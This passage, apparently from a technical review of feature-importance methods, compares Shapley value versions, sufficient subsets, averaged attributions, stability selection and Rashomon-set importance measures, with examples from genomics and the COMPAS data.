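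Two further experiments match each version of Shapley values to a purpose. In the first, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by each version. They then set the top features to their averages, one at a time, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This result was guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional value of a feature is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, which is how much the score falls when the feature is set to its average. The experiment illustrates what interventional values measure, but it couldn't have favoured the conditional ones.

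In a second, more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by interventional values, because the conditional values gave some credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. But an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, did about as well with interventional values. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours. In either case, a gene with no effect on the response can still get credit for being correlated with one that has an effect, so an explanation that is true to the data does not necessarily identify causes.

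### Objections to both versions

Chen and colleagues also report criticisms of each version. Janzing and colleagues, and Sundararajan and Najmi, object that conditional values can be nonzero for features that a model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed an axiom, Dummy, that rules this out by requiring a value of zero for any feature whose changes never alter the output. Interventional values satisfy the axiom, but Frye and colleagues object that calculating them means running the model on impossible inputs, such as a patient with readings three degrees apart on two thermometers that always agree.

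The score 101·x1 − 100·x2 illustrates this second objection. It equals x1 whenever the thermometers agree, so it matches f on every record. For a patient two degrees above average, its interventional values are 202 and −200. These look absurd for a score of 2, and they depend entirely on inputs that never occurred in the data. But they also expose a real weakness, because a difference of only 0.1 degrees between the thermometers would shift the score by about ten, and such differences may become common once the equipment fails, even though they are impossible while it works.

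Kumar and colleagues argue that having two versions of Shapley values is an irreconcilable problem for using them as attributions. Chen and colleagues answer that each version is meaningful in the right context. This seems correct, provided that analysts always say which version they used. "The Shapley value of x2" is incomplete without the version, just as "the Rashomon set" is incomplete without a tolerance. For identifying which inputs a fixed model uses, the interventional version is the better choice because it assigns zero to any input the model doesn't use.

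Despite its name, the interventional version changes only the model's inputs and ignores how changing one feature would affect the others in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a third version that accounts for these effects. If a patient's temperature drives both thermometers, warming the second by hand would leave the first unchanged, so the causal values for f are (2, 0). If the first thermometer instead copied its reading from the second, warming the second would change both, and the causal values would be (1, 1). The conditional values are (1, 1) in both cases, because the two arrangements produce the same data. To use the causal version, the analyst has to know which arrangement is real.

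The conditional version is also harder to use in practice. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that an analyst must estimate how the unknown features depend on the known ones, which is difficult, while the interventional version avoids this step. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two versions a source of controversy, and compares both in a fairness audit of four prediction tasks based on US census data.

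### Several sufficient parts of one input

An attribution divides credit among features, but it may not show whether the model's output depended on all of them. Suppose the monitor's score were the larger of the two readings. If a patient had a fever, either thermometer would be enough to set off the alarm. Someone who ablated one reading at a time would find that the alarm still sounded, and might wrongly conclude that the monitor used neither reading.

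Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, propose a method for such cases. They define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features whose values alone keep the model's output at or above a threshold when all the other features are masked. They usually mask a feature by replacing it with its average. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Starting from the full input, it repeatedly masks whichever feature lowers the output least, until every feature is masked.
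2. It restores the features in reverse order, starting with the one it masked last, until the output reaches the threshold. The restored features form one sufficient subset.
3. It sets that subset aside and repeats the search on the remaining features, stopping when they can no longer reach the threshold together.

Carter and colleagues applied this to a neural network that predicts how highly a beer reviewer rated a beer's aroma. In one long, enthusiastic review, they found three subsets of words with no words in common, each of which was enough for a positive prediction. An explanation that listed only one subset would correctly state what was enough, but would be wrong if it implied that the prediction depended on those words. The result concerns the input, and does not show whether the network has a separate internal mechanism for each subset.

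The list of subsets can be incomplete because the algorithm never uses a feature twice. If a rule needs any two of three equally important features, there are three sufficient pairs. The algorithm finds one pair, sets it aside, and stops because the remaining feature is not enough. It also returns nothing when the average input would get the same decision, since no particular part of the case is then needed to produce it.

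The table compares five rules for the fever monitor. The rules agree whenever both thermometers give the same reading, and all of them give a score of 2 to a patient whose readings are both two degrees above average. The sufficient subsets are for an alarm threshold of 1.5, and the last column gives the score if the second thermometer fails and reads 0.

| Score | Interventional values | Conditional values | Sufficient subsets | Score after the failure |
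|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | {x1} | 2 |
| x2 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | {x2} | 0 |
| Average of the two | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | {x1, x2} | 1 |
| Larger of the two | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | {x1} and {x2} | 2 |
| 101·x1 − 100·x2 | 202, −200 | 1, 1 | {x1} | 202 |

The conditional values are the same for every rule because they depend only on outputs for inputs that occur in the data. This helps someone who wants an explanation that stays the same when retraining replaces one rule with another, but it doesn't help a nurse who needs to know which thermometer the alarm depends on. The interventional values are more useful to her, though they are the same for the rule that averages the readings and the rule that takes the larger one. The sufficient subsets differ between those two rules, and only the rule that takes the larger reading will still sound the alarm whichever thermometer fails.

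### When equally accurate models stop agreeing

The failed thermometer also shows why multiplicity can make explaining a single model more valuable. Before the failure, f = x1 and g = x2 have the same accuracy, but afterwards one still detects fevers while the other never does. An operator cannot tell from the accuracy figure which one the hospital installed. If all accurate models behaved alike in every situation, the operator could rely on that figure and ignore how the model works.

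D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found many real cases of this kind. One involves scores that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many variants are so highly correlated that analysts group them into clusters and use one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues used data from a mostly British population to build 1,000 scores, each with a different choice of variants. The scores performed similarly on new British cases, but their performance varied far more on people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, so an analyst could not have used the British results to pick the scores that would transfer well. The variants chosen by a standard method did slightly better than random choices on the British cases,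 but no better on the others.

Neural networks behaved differently even when they differed only in the random numbers used in training. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, which averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. They also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. The copies' performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras but noticeably different ones for the new camera.

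The differences can also involve social stereotypes. In a task where language models score how similar two sentences are, D'Amour and colleagues measured how closely each model's association of jobs with men or women followed US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across models, while their scores on the task stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A model's task score did not reliably predict how strong its stereotypes were.

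Most of these experiments tested how the models behaved without explaining which features they used. D'Amour recommends such behavioural tests, along with clearer requirements and more use of expert knowledge. He is less hopeful about averaging many models, because the average can perform worse on these tests than the best individual model. Behavioural tests are not enough on their own, because they cover only the failures that someone has thought of. An explanation can suggest what else to test. For example, an engineer who knows that a monitor reads only the second thermometer knows to test what happens when that thermometer is unplugged.

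Carter and colleagues provide some evidence that explanations can reveal differences between rival models. They compared two kinds of neural network on beer reviews and two on handwritten digits, with similar accuracy in each pair. A subset of the input that was sufficient for one network's prediction was usually not sufficient for the other's. One of the digit networks relied mainly on a few connected strokes, while the other used pixels spread over the whole digit. Carter and colleagues inferred that the first would more easily mistake other handwritten characters for digits if they contained the same strokes.

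However, knowing a model's features is not always enough to predict how it will fail. Anyone could list the variants in each of the 1,000 genetic scores, but predicting which scores would transfer also requires knowing which variants affect eye pressure and how correlations among the variants differ between populations.

### Using information without reading it

The statement "f does not use x2" has a similar limit. It is true in the sense that changing x2 alone never changes the score. But x1 carries all the information in x2, so the monitor would produce the same alarms on these data if it used x2 instead of x1. A feature that carries information about another is called a proxy for it. Waist circumference is a partial proxy for BMI in the mortality model, and variables 12 and 17 are proxies for each other in Breiman's hepatitis data.

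Proxies matter most when someone removes a feature to prevent discrimination. Suppose a city has two districts of equal size. Group A makes up 90% of the northern district and 10% of the southern district, and everyone else belongs to group B. A lender that refuses everyone from the north and no one else doesn't use an applicant's group, so changing the group on the application form would not change any decision. Yet the lender refuses 90% of group A and 10% of group B.

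Interventional Shapley values would give group membership no credit for these refusals, while conditional values would give it some. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional values to detect such hidden dependence, though they note that simpler checks of correlations among features can also find proxies. A positive conditional value is only a warning, because it does not show why the proxy predicts the outcome. Waist circumference may predict death partly for reasons unrelated to BMI, and conditional values for the mortality model would give BMI credit either way. A lender that says its model "does not use" group membership should therefore also report how well the features it uses predict membership, and how often it refuses each group.

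## What does a reported list of important features describe?

A list of important features can describe one fixed model exactly, but the lists in scientific papers often describe something else. Researchers usually tune a model, calculate attributions, average them over several runs, keep the highest-scoring features and look for a biological pattern among them. Each step can change what the list describes.

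Lewis and Kemp (2021), in *Integration of machine learning and genome-scale metabolic modeling identifies multi-omics biomarkers*, used this kind of approach to study why some tumours resist radiation therapy. They trained boosted decision trees on the activity of about 22,800 genes in 915 tumours, 199 of them resistant, and chose the settings with an automated search. They scored each gene with SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, by averaging the absolute size of the gene's contribution over all the tumours. The 782 highest-scoring genes accounted for 95% of the total score. Earlier research had already linked ten of the top 50 to radiation response. Lewis and Kemp then looked for biological processes whose genes were unusually common among the 782, and concluded that resistant tumours have a disrupted metabolism, although the scores describe the classifier rather than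 the tumours.

### Tuning changes the ranking

In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) measured how much the choice of settings matters when telling tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. Bensmail split the samples into training and test sets in 100 ways and fitted 100 logistic regressions to each split, each with a different value of C, from 0.001 to 1,000. C controls regularisation, the penalty on large weights, and a smaller C means a stronger penalty.

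This penalty shrinks weights without removing genes, so all 10,000 models used all 1,000 genes and had the same support. A list of the top 50 genes therefore included only the highest-ranked of the genes a model used. Bensmail did not test penalties that produce sparse models.

On average, the models classified 98.4% of test samples correctly, and accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points between the strongly and weakly regularised models. But they ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for the strongly regularised models in 73 of the 100 splits and for the weakly regularised models in none. The gene CCK was in the top 50 for the strongly regularised models in 2 splits and for the weakly regularised models in 87. These differences must come from C, because all the models for a given split used the same patients and each value of C has a single best set of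 weights.

The gap in accuracy is small but not negligible. The strongly regularised models were more accurate in 96 of the 100 splits, and because errors were rare, the small gap amounts to about an eighth fewer errors. Bensmail's tolerance of one percentage point is more than half the average error rate. An analyst with a stricter tolerance could reasonably prefer the strongly regularised models, and with them HMGCS2.

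The ranking may change because of how the penalty affects the weights. When the penalty is very strong, a gene's weight is roughly proportional to its own covariance with the label. As the penalty weakens, the weight depends more on what the gene adds to the other 999. Another of Bensmail's results is consistent with this. Of the 12 genes most typical of the strongly regularised models, ten separated tumours from normal tissue in the same direction at most of the 30 sites that supplied enough samples. Only five of the 12 genes most typical of the weakly regularised models did so. Bensmail suspects that correlations among the genes are responsible, but has not established this.

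### What an average describes

Analysts often average attributions over many models to even out each model's peculiarities. But the top features of an average need not be the top features of any model. Suppose one model gives genes A, B, C and D importances of 9, 5, 0 and 1, and another gives them 1, 0, 5 and 9. The top two genes are A and B in the first model and C and D in the second. The averages are 5, 2.5, 2.5 and 5, so the reported pair is A and D, which is not the top pair in either model.

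Bensmail proposes a measure of this mismatch called model-relative provenance. If P is the reported panel of features and T_i is the list of top features from model i, then

prov(P) = the largest value, over all the models averaged, of |P ∩ T_i| / |P|.

The provenance is 1 if at least one model's top features include the whole panel. In the four-gene example, it is 1/2.

To see what averaging does, Bensmail simulated 50 analysts. Each drew ten of the splits and took ten models from each, with C spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 10. The analyst scaled the 100 sets of attributions to the same overall size, averaged them and reported the top 50 genes as a panel. On average, a panel shared 41 of its 50 genes with the closest of the 100 models. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 panels. Seven of the ten values of C were at the weakly regularised end, so the average mostly reflected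 models that ranked this gene low.

The analyst had not chosen the closest model. Bensmail moved the grid of C values to seven positions, with 50 simulated analysts at each, and found a rank correlation of 0.92 between the centre of the grid and the C of the closest model. The table gives five of the positions. Its last two columns show the average share of each of two groups of genes that was included in the panels. The first group is the 11 genes that were reliably in the top 50 only under the strongest penalties, and the second is the four that were reliably there only under weak ones.

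| Centre of the grid (C) | Typical C of the closest model | Strong-penalty genes included | Weak-penalty genes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 43% | 59% |
| 0.316 | 0.02 | 27% | 87% |
| 1 | 0.03 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 16% | 100% |

If an analyst reports only the panel and its accuracy, readers cannot know about this choice. Another problem is that the closest model lacks about nine of the panel's genes. In 43 of the 50 original simulations, the panel combined genes typical of strong and weak regularisation more fully than any of the models the analyst had averaged. The accuracy figures described those models, and nobody had tested a model with that combination of top genes.

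Averaged attributions can describe a real predictor if the analyst builds an ensemble that averages the models' scores. Shapley values are additive, so the ensemble's attributions equal the averages of the models' attributions, provided that all the calculations use the same patients and reference data. The analyst would have to average the raw, signed attributions and report the ensemble's own accuracy. The equality breaks if the analyst first scales each model's attributions, as in the simulation, or takes their absolute values.

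Averaging does little harm when the models already agree. Bensmail also trained sets of boosted trees that differed only in their random numbers, and the trees' attributions were almost identical. Their top genes included most of those typical of the strongly regularised regressions, which suggests that these genes do not appear merely because of a heavy penalty.

### A panel that matches no model

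Bensmail then reconstructed Lewis and Kemp's gene-activity workflow from public records and refitted it on 20 random splits of the same 915 tumours. The refits had an average AUC of 0.813, compared with the 0.85 that Lewis and Kemp reported, but any two refits shared only about nine of their top 50 genes. The averaged panel in this test comes from these refits and is not the list that Lewis and Kemp published.

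The top-50 list of the refit closest to the averaged panel contained 23 of the panel's 50 genes. On average, a gene in the panel ranked in the top 50 in 7.4 of the 20 refits, and no gene ranked in the top 50 in all 20. The choice of patients for calculating the attributions did not cause this disagreement. When Bensmail explained two refits using the same 40 patients, their top-50 lists had a Jaccard index of 0.108, compared with 0.887 for one refit explained using two separate groups of 40.

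Such a panel may still estimate how heavily the training procedure tends to rely on each gene across different sets of patients. That can be useful, but a doctor cannot learn from it which genes the installed classifier uses.

Reporting more genes does not solve the problem. With 500 genes per list, the average Jaccard index between refits rises to 0.577, so two lists share about 366 genes. Bensmail attributes the increase to the length of the lists, but two random lists of 500 from the 22,835 genes would share only about 11. More likely, each refit uses far fewer than 500 genes, and the ranking fills the remaining places with unused genes in the same order each time. This would also explain why the closest refit contains only 28% of an averaged panel of 500. If so, much of the apparent agreement is among genes the models don't use.

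### How often does a method select a feature?

An analyst can count how often a method selects each feature instead of averaging importances. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) introduced a version that limits the expected number of wrongly selected features. The analyst draws a random half of the cases, runs a selection method such as the lasso on them, and records which features it selects. After about 100 repetitions, the analyst keeps the features selected in at least a fraction π of the runs, typically between 60% and 90%.

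Let p be the number of available features and q the average number that the method selects from each half. Meinshausen and Bühlmann call a feature noise if its true weight is zero, and write V for the number of noise features that pass the threshold. They prove that, for thresholds above one half, the expected value of V is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)·p).

Suppose there are 20,000 genes, the lasso selects 100 of them from each half, and the threshold is 90%. The argument then has four steps:

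1. If the lasso does no worse than random guessing and treats all noise genes alike, it selects any particular noise gene from a given half with a probability of at most 100/20,000 = 0.005.
2. Two halves with no patients in common are independent samples, so the probability that both select the gene is at most 0.005² = 0.000025.
3. A gene with a selection frequency of 90% is missing from at most 10% of the halves. If we split the patients into two halves at random, both halves must therefore select it at least 80% of the time.
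4. A quantity that averages at most 0.000025 can reach 0.8 with a probability of at most 0.000025/0.8, or about 0.00003. Over 20,000 genes, this gives an expected 0.625 noise genes at most.

The assumption that the method treats all noise genes alike is strong, and it can fail if one noise gene closely tracks a useful gene and the others do not. Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the bound on real measurements with simulated outcomes, where the assumption probably failed, and the number of false selections still stayed close to the intended limit. Later bounds by Shah and Samworth need neither this assumption nor the one about random guessing, as *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes. But in their general form, they limit how many features that the method would rarely select end up on the list, and these need not be the features with no true effect.

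A feature can have a substitute even if it has a high selection frequency, meaning that a method keeps choosing it when the sample of patients changes. If gene B is a slightly noisier copy of gene A, the lasso may select A every time and B never, although a model that used B instead would predict almost as well.

A low selection frequency is even harder to interpret, because near-copies of a feature can "split the vote", as Shah and Samworth put it. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove this for a simple case in which an outcome depends strongly on an unmeasured quantity and slightly less strongly on a measured feature. The analyst also has two very accurate readings of the unmeasured quantity. The lasso usually selects one of these readings first, more or less at random, and then the weaker feature. As the sample grows, the selection frequencies approach 50% for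 each reading and 100% for the weaker feature. A 60% threshold then discards both readings and keeps only the weaker feature.

In a simulation with ten such readings, many weaker features were selected more often than any of the ten. For most model sizes, the features that stability selection ranked highest predicted worse than the lasso's own selection. Breiman gave the same explanation for the two interchangeable hepatitis variables. In an extreme case, where a method selects 20 of 20,000 equally good genes, each gene would be selected about 0.1% of the time, so the final list would be empty even though almost any 20 genes would predict well.

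Faletto and Bien's remedy is to group correlated features and count how often the method selects at least one member of each group. In their example with two readings, the method would select at least one of the pair nearly 100% of the time. This is evidence that the information shared by the group is useful, but it does not single out one member. The result also depends on how the analyst forms the groups.

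A list based on selection frequencies can also contain features that never all appear in the same model. If four genes are each missing from a different quarter of the fitted models, each has a frequency of 75%, yet no model contains all four. Bensmail kept genes that were in the top 50 of at least 70% of an analyst's regressions. At least one model contained all 24 resulting genes, but the list included none of the 11 genes specific to the strongest penalties. In the reconstructed radiation workflow, the same rule left four genes, and a 90% threshold usually left none.

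### Training models to disagree

Repeated runs of one workflow explore only the models that the workflow tends to produce. Chak and Anderson (2026), in *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*, instead trained new models to differ from earlier ones. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

loss + α · average of 1/(1 + δ),

where δ measures how far the new model's important features are from those of an earlier model, and α sets how much this difference matters. After training one model, they added it to the set that the next one had to avoid.

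They applied the method to gene activity in breast tumours, using a type of neural network designed to identify cancer subtypes. They measured a gene's importance by the size of the weights leading from it into the network, and the penalty discouraged overlap between the models' top 25 genes. For comparison, they trained ten networks in the usual way. The top-25 lists from these ten networks contained 65 different genes, nine of which appeared in every list. The three networks trained with the penalty shared no top-25 genes, so their lists contained 75 different genes.

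The new networks classified 82.2%, 78.2% and 80.6% of the test cases correctly, all within the ordinary networks' range of 77.5% to 83.6%. But the third network's sparsity loss, a penalty that encourages a network to rely on few genes, was about seven times the ordinary average. Its top 25 genes may therefore describe less of what it used than the shorter lists from sparser networks do. Chak and Anderson expect performance to fall as the process continues and the remaining alternatives get worse.

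They also overstate one result by describing the new lists in their conclusion as entirely disjoint from those of the ten ordinary networks. Of the 75 genes in the new lists, 26 appeared in at least one ordinary list. Even if the top-25 lists were disjoint, the networks could still use some of the same genes, since a gene ranked 26th can still affect the output.

Even so, the experiment shows why agreement between ordinary runs is weak evidence that a feature is necessary. Nine genes appeared in all ten ordinary lists, but each could appear in at most one of the three new lists. Each was therefore missing from the top 25 of at least two new networks, whose test accuracy did not fall below the ordinary range. Measuring the range of a feature's importance across all good models would show more directly whether it is necessary.

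### Are the lists only candidates for experiments?

A researcher might defend a gene list as only a set of candidates for laboratory tests, and this is a good defence for an individual gene. If an experiment shows that blocking a gene makes tumours sensitive to radiation, the result holds however the researcher found the gene. Different lists can also each contain good candidates. Bensmail found consistent evidence from protein measurements in other studies for six genes that distinguished strong from weak regularisation. Five were typical of strong regularisation and one of weak, and all six changed in the expected direction in Bensmail's data.

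Laboratories can test only a few candidates, so the list affects what they find. Bensmail simulated researchers who took the top ten genes from each of two averaged panels, with grids centred at C = 0.01 and C = 10. The average accuracies for the two grids differed by 0.06 percentage points. The two shortlists shared 6.8 genes on average, but only 2.4 when the researchers first set aside the 25 genes that both kinds of model reliably ranked highly, assuming these were already well known.

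A laboratory could miss a gene such as HMGCS2. Other studies have found less of its protein in colorectal tumours than in normal tissue, yet none of the 50 simulated panels from the original grid included it. Someone who only wants candidate genes has little reason to average the models. It would make more sense to pool the top genes from clearly different models and record which models each gene came from. High accuracy from a classifier built on the final list would be poor evidence for the candidates, because classifiers built on random genes are sometimes about as accurate.

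Researchers don't always follow the statistical ranking either. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, examined 148 studies of gene activity. The studies found statistically significant changes in 18,295 genes, but their titles and abstracts named only 161 of them, and these were much better studied than the rest. Some of this preference may be practical. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* reports that neglected genes tend to be active in fewer tissues and to have properties that make them harder to study with standard methods. The genes named in an abstract may reflect what researchers already know as much as what a model found.

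The defence also does not cover conclusions that researchers draw from the list as a whole. They usually look for a biological theme by testing for enrichment, that is, whether genes with a known function are more common in the list than in a background set. The choice of background can create the theme, as Bensmail's 1,000 genes show. These were the genes whose activity varied most, and 110 of them belonged to a category of antibody-related genes before any model was trained. Compared with the whole genome, a list drawn from them could suggest a theme of immunity even if the model had no preference for such genes.

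In the reconstructed radiation workflow, Bensmail used all the measured genes as the background. The averaged panel of 50 showed no significant enrichment, and neither did ten of the 20 individual refits. This does not refute Lewis and Kemp, who analysed 782 genes and used different categories. They also measured the levels of small molecules in radiation-sensitive and radiation-resistant cancer cells in the laboratory, and found an average correlation of 0.43, which is moderate, with predictions from separate models of cell metabolism. That is some evidence for a link between metabolism and resistance, but it does not test whether the genes at the top of the classifier's ranking affect resistance.

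## Can importance be stated for all good models at once?

A feature is not necessary just because similar models agree on it, as Chak and Anderson showed by training networks to disagree. To claim that good models need a feature, an analyst has to know the least that any good model can rely on it.

### The least and the most a good model can rely on a feature

Fisher and colleagues start with a measure for one fixed model, called model reliance. The analyst scrambles a feature, so that each case gets the value from some other case, and divides the new loss by the original:

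MR_j(f) = (loss of f after scrambling feature j) / (original loss of f).

A model whose loss rises from 0.20 to 0.30 has a reliance of 1.5, and a model that ignores the feature has a reliance of 1. Some researchers subtract the two losses instead of dividing them, so a model that ignores the feature has a reliance of 0.

Model class reliance is the range of this number over the Rashomon set:

[ minimum of MR_j(f), maximum of MR_j(f) ], for all f in R(ε).

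Every good model in the class relies on the feature if the minimum is well above 1, and none relies on it much if the maximum is close to 1. A range from 1 to 3 means that some good models do not rely on the feature while others rely on it heavily. Parikh describes variables with narrow ranges as robustly important, but a narrow range near 1 means that no good model relies on the variable much.

Fisher and colleagues used the range to study COMPAS, whose formula is secret. They used public data on 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to build models that predict a defendant's COMPAS score for violent reoffending from five features. They counted a model as good if its squared error was at most about 10% above that of a reference model. They scrambled the features in two groups.

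| Features scrambled together | Reliance of the reference model | Range over good models | 95% confidence interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, number of prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

So the score can be predicted well without race or sex, but not without the other three features. To apply these ranges to COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues have to assume that their model class contains a good model that relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS does. They also warn that prior convictions can act as a proxy for race, because arrest rates differ between racial groups. Low reliance on race therefore doesn't show how much racial information enters the score through the criminal record.

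### Why separate ranges fail for copies

A feature-by-feature range can hide the fact that two features are indispensable together. Suppose that y = x1 + noise, where x1 has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.5, and that x2 is an exact copy of x1. Consider the models

f = βx1 + (1 − β)x2, with β between 0 and 1.

Since x1 and x2 are equal, f equals x1 for any β, and all these models have a squared-error loss of 0.5. Scrambling x1 shifts each prediction by β times the difference between two independent readings. That difference has variance 2, so the loss rises to 0.5 + 2β² and the reliance on x1 is 1 + 4β². By the same argument, the reliance on x2 is 1 + 4(1 − β)².

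| β | Reliance on x1 | Reliance on x2 | Reliance on the pair, scrambled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Each feature has an importance range from 1 to 5, so at least one good model does not use it. An analyst who read only the two minimums might drop both features, and the best remaining prediction would be a constant with a loss of 1.5, three times the original. Removing one feature and refitting would not reveal this problem either, because the new model would use the other copy.

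The maximum can mislead too. If β can take any value, the class includes 101·x1 − 100·x2, whose reliance on x1 is 40,805. Fisher and colleagues limit the size of the weights, which rules out such models but also affects the maximum. In the COMPAS analysis, 3.61 was the highest reliance that any model in the class could have, good or bad.

They also define a conditional version, which scrambles a feature only among cases that have the same values for the other features. Scrambling one of the two copies this way changes nothing, so the conditional reliance is 1 for every β. This correctly shows that x1 contains no information that x2 lacks, but it doesn't show how much a model uses x1.

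### Scoring groups, and choosing them

Scrambling x1 and x2 together solves the problem, since every model in the table has a reliance of 5 on the pair. Fisher and colleagues' definition already allows for groups, but deciding which groups to score is difficult.

For sparse classifiers, every good model needs at least one feature from a group if every good support includes a member of that group. In the earlier example with features A, B, C and D, the good supports at the wide tolerance were {A, C}, {B, C}, {A, D} and {B, D}. No single feature is in all four, but each support contains either A or B and either C or D. Grouping features by correlation would find {A, B}, because B is a near-copy of A, but could easily miss {C, D}, because nothing in the example makes C and D correlated.

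Trying every group is not practical, as 20,000 features have about 200 million pairs alone. A group that is too small can leave out a substitute. If a third copy of x1 exists, for example, the minimum for {x1, x2} falls back to 1. A group that is too large passes the test trivially, and adding a useless feature to an indispensable group leaves it indispensable. In the disease example, an extreme case, any 20 of the 20,000 gene readings predict equally well, so a group must contain at least 19,981 genes to have a member in every support of size 20. "Good models need at least one of these 19,981 genes" is true, but it would not help a biologist choose an experiment.

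### Importance clouds

Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, keep more information than separate ranges do. They record each good model's reliance on every feature as one point in a space with one dimension per feature. The cloud is the set of all these points. For the two copies, it is a curve from (5, 1) through (2, 2) to (1, 5). Unlike the separate ranges, the cloud shows that no good model has a reliance of 1 on both copies, because the curve never reaches (1, 1).

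A cloud with many dimensions is hard to visualize, so Dong and Rudin plot two features at a time. These plots reveal substitution between two features but can miss substitution among three or more. If three features are identical, a model that uses only the third appears at (1, 1) in the plot of the other two, which shows that it relies on neither but not that it uses the third instead.

The method was also applied to 7,214 defendants from Broward County, this time to predict who would actually reoffend within two years. Among good logistic regressions, reliance on prior criminal history reached about 1.13 and reliance on race about 1.05. Models near the maximum for race had a reliance on criminal history of only 1.025 to 1.075, while models near the maximum for criminal history relied less on race, so the two features can partly replace each other. Some good models ignored race altogether,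 which is evidence against inferring from one model that race must be a factor.

The cloud can also help an analyst choose a model. In survey data on whether drivers would accept a coupon for a coffee shop, Dong and Rudin distrusted the answers about having no urgent destination, because the survey put nobody in an urgent situation. They found a good model whose reliance on that feature was 1.06 instead of 1.10, though its logistic loss was about 3% higher and it relied slightly more on several other features.

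### Rankings on which every good model agrees

Laberge and colleagues, in *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021), rank features by importance instead of reporting exact scores. They rank one feature above another only if every good model agrees on that order, and otherwise leave the pair unranked, which makes the ranking a partial order.

Dong and Rudin's ranges for the coupon data are enough to work out part of such an order.

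| Feature | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Never drinks coffee | 1.19 | 1.31 |
| No urgent destination | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| Coffee shop in the same direction | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Coupon expires in one day | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Driving with friends | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Male | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Sunny weather | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The lowest reliance on never drinking coffee is above the highest reliance on any other feature, so it ranks first in every good model. Comparing ranges in this way determines the order of 12 of the 21 pairs of features, but not the other nine, which include the pair of urgent destination and the shop's direction.

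The importance ranges of two features can overlap even when every good model puts the features in the same order. Even the model chosen for its low reliance on the urgent destination relies on it slightly more than on the shop's direction, at 1.06 against 1.05. The analyst has to compare the two features within each good model, and can rank one above the other only if the order is the same in all of them. A wider tolerance admits more models, so it can remove rankings from a partial order but never add any. The two copies cannot be ranked, because x1 is more important when β is above one half and x2 is more important when β is below it.

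### How common is reliance among good models?

Ranges and partial orders both depend on the most extreme models in the set, and these can change a great deal with the sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from an artificial data set with 124 cases. The Rashomon set contained ten trees for some samples and more than ten thousand for others. One feature's importance, measured as a difference in loss, ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. Two analysts with these samples would disagree about whether good models can do without the feature.

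The Rashomon importance distribution averages over the samples:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample and find every good model for it.
2. Calculate how much each of these models relies on feature j, and find the share whose reliance is at most k.
3. Repeat for many samples and average the shares, so that every sample counts equally however many good models it has.

Doing this for every k gives a full distribution of reliance instead of two endpoints. Rudin and colleagues recommend using the distribution because replacing a single observation can change an ordinary importance score.

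Donnelly and colleagues applied the method to 14,614 HIV-infected cells from two donors. They used sparse decision trees to predict whether a cell had a high or low level of HIV RNA from 100 measurements of gene activity and DNA packaging. The top feature was LINC00486, a gene that nobody had studied in connection with HIV. Across 738 bootstrap samples, an average of 78.4% of the good trees had a positive reliance on it. Three genes that earlier research had linked to HIV also ranked highly.

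This is a reason to study LINC00486, but Donnelly and colleagues describe the result as strong evidence that the gene is necessary for good models. Their own figures contradict that. In 96.2% of the samples, the range of reliance on the gene included zero, so a good tree nearly always could be built without it. The distribution measures how common reliance is among good models, and a common feature can still have substitutes. The percentage also counts trees rather than supports, so a support whose features can be arranged in many ways gets extra weight.

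Donnelly and colleagues also prove that their estimate approaches the importance of each feature in the process that generated the data. The proof assumes that models with nearly the right loss have nearly the right importances. Duplicate features violate this assumption. If x2 is a copy of x1 and the true process uses only x1, a model that uses x2 instead has exactly the right loss but the wrong importances. In tests on four artificial problems, the method's intervals contained the true importance about 95% of the time, but in at least two of those problems the features were independent, so no feature could substitute for another.

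### Variables that nobody measured

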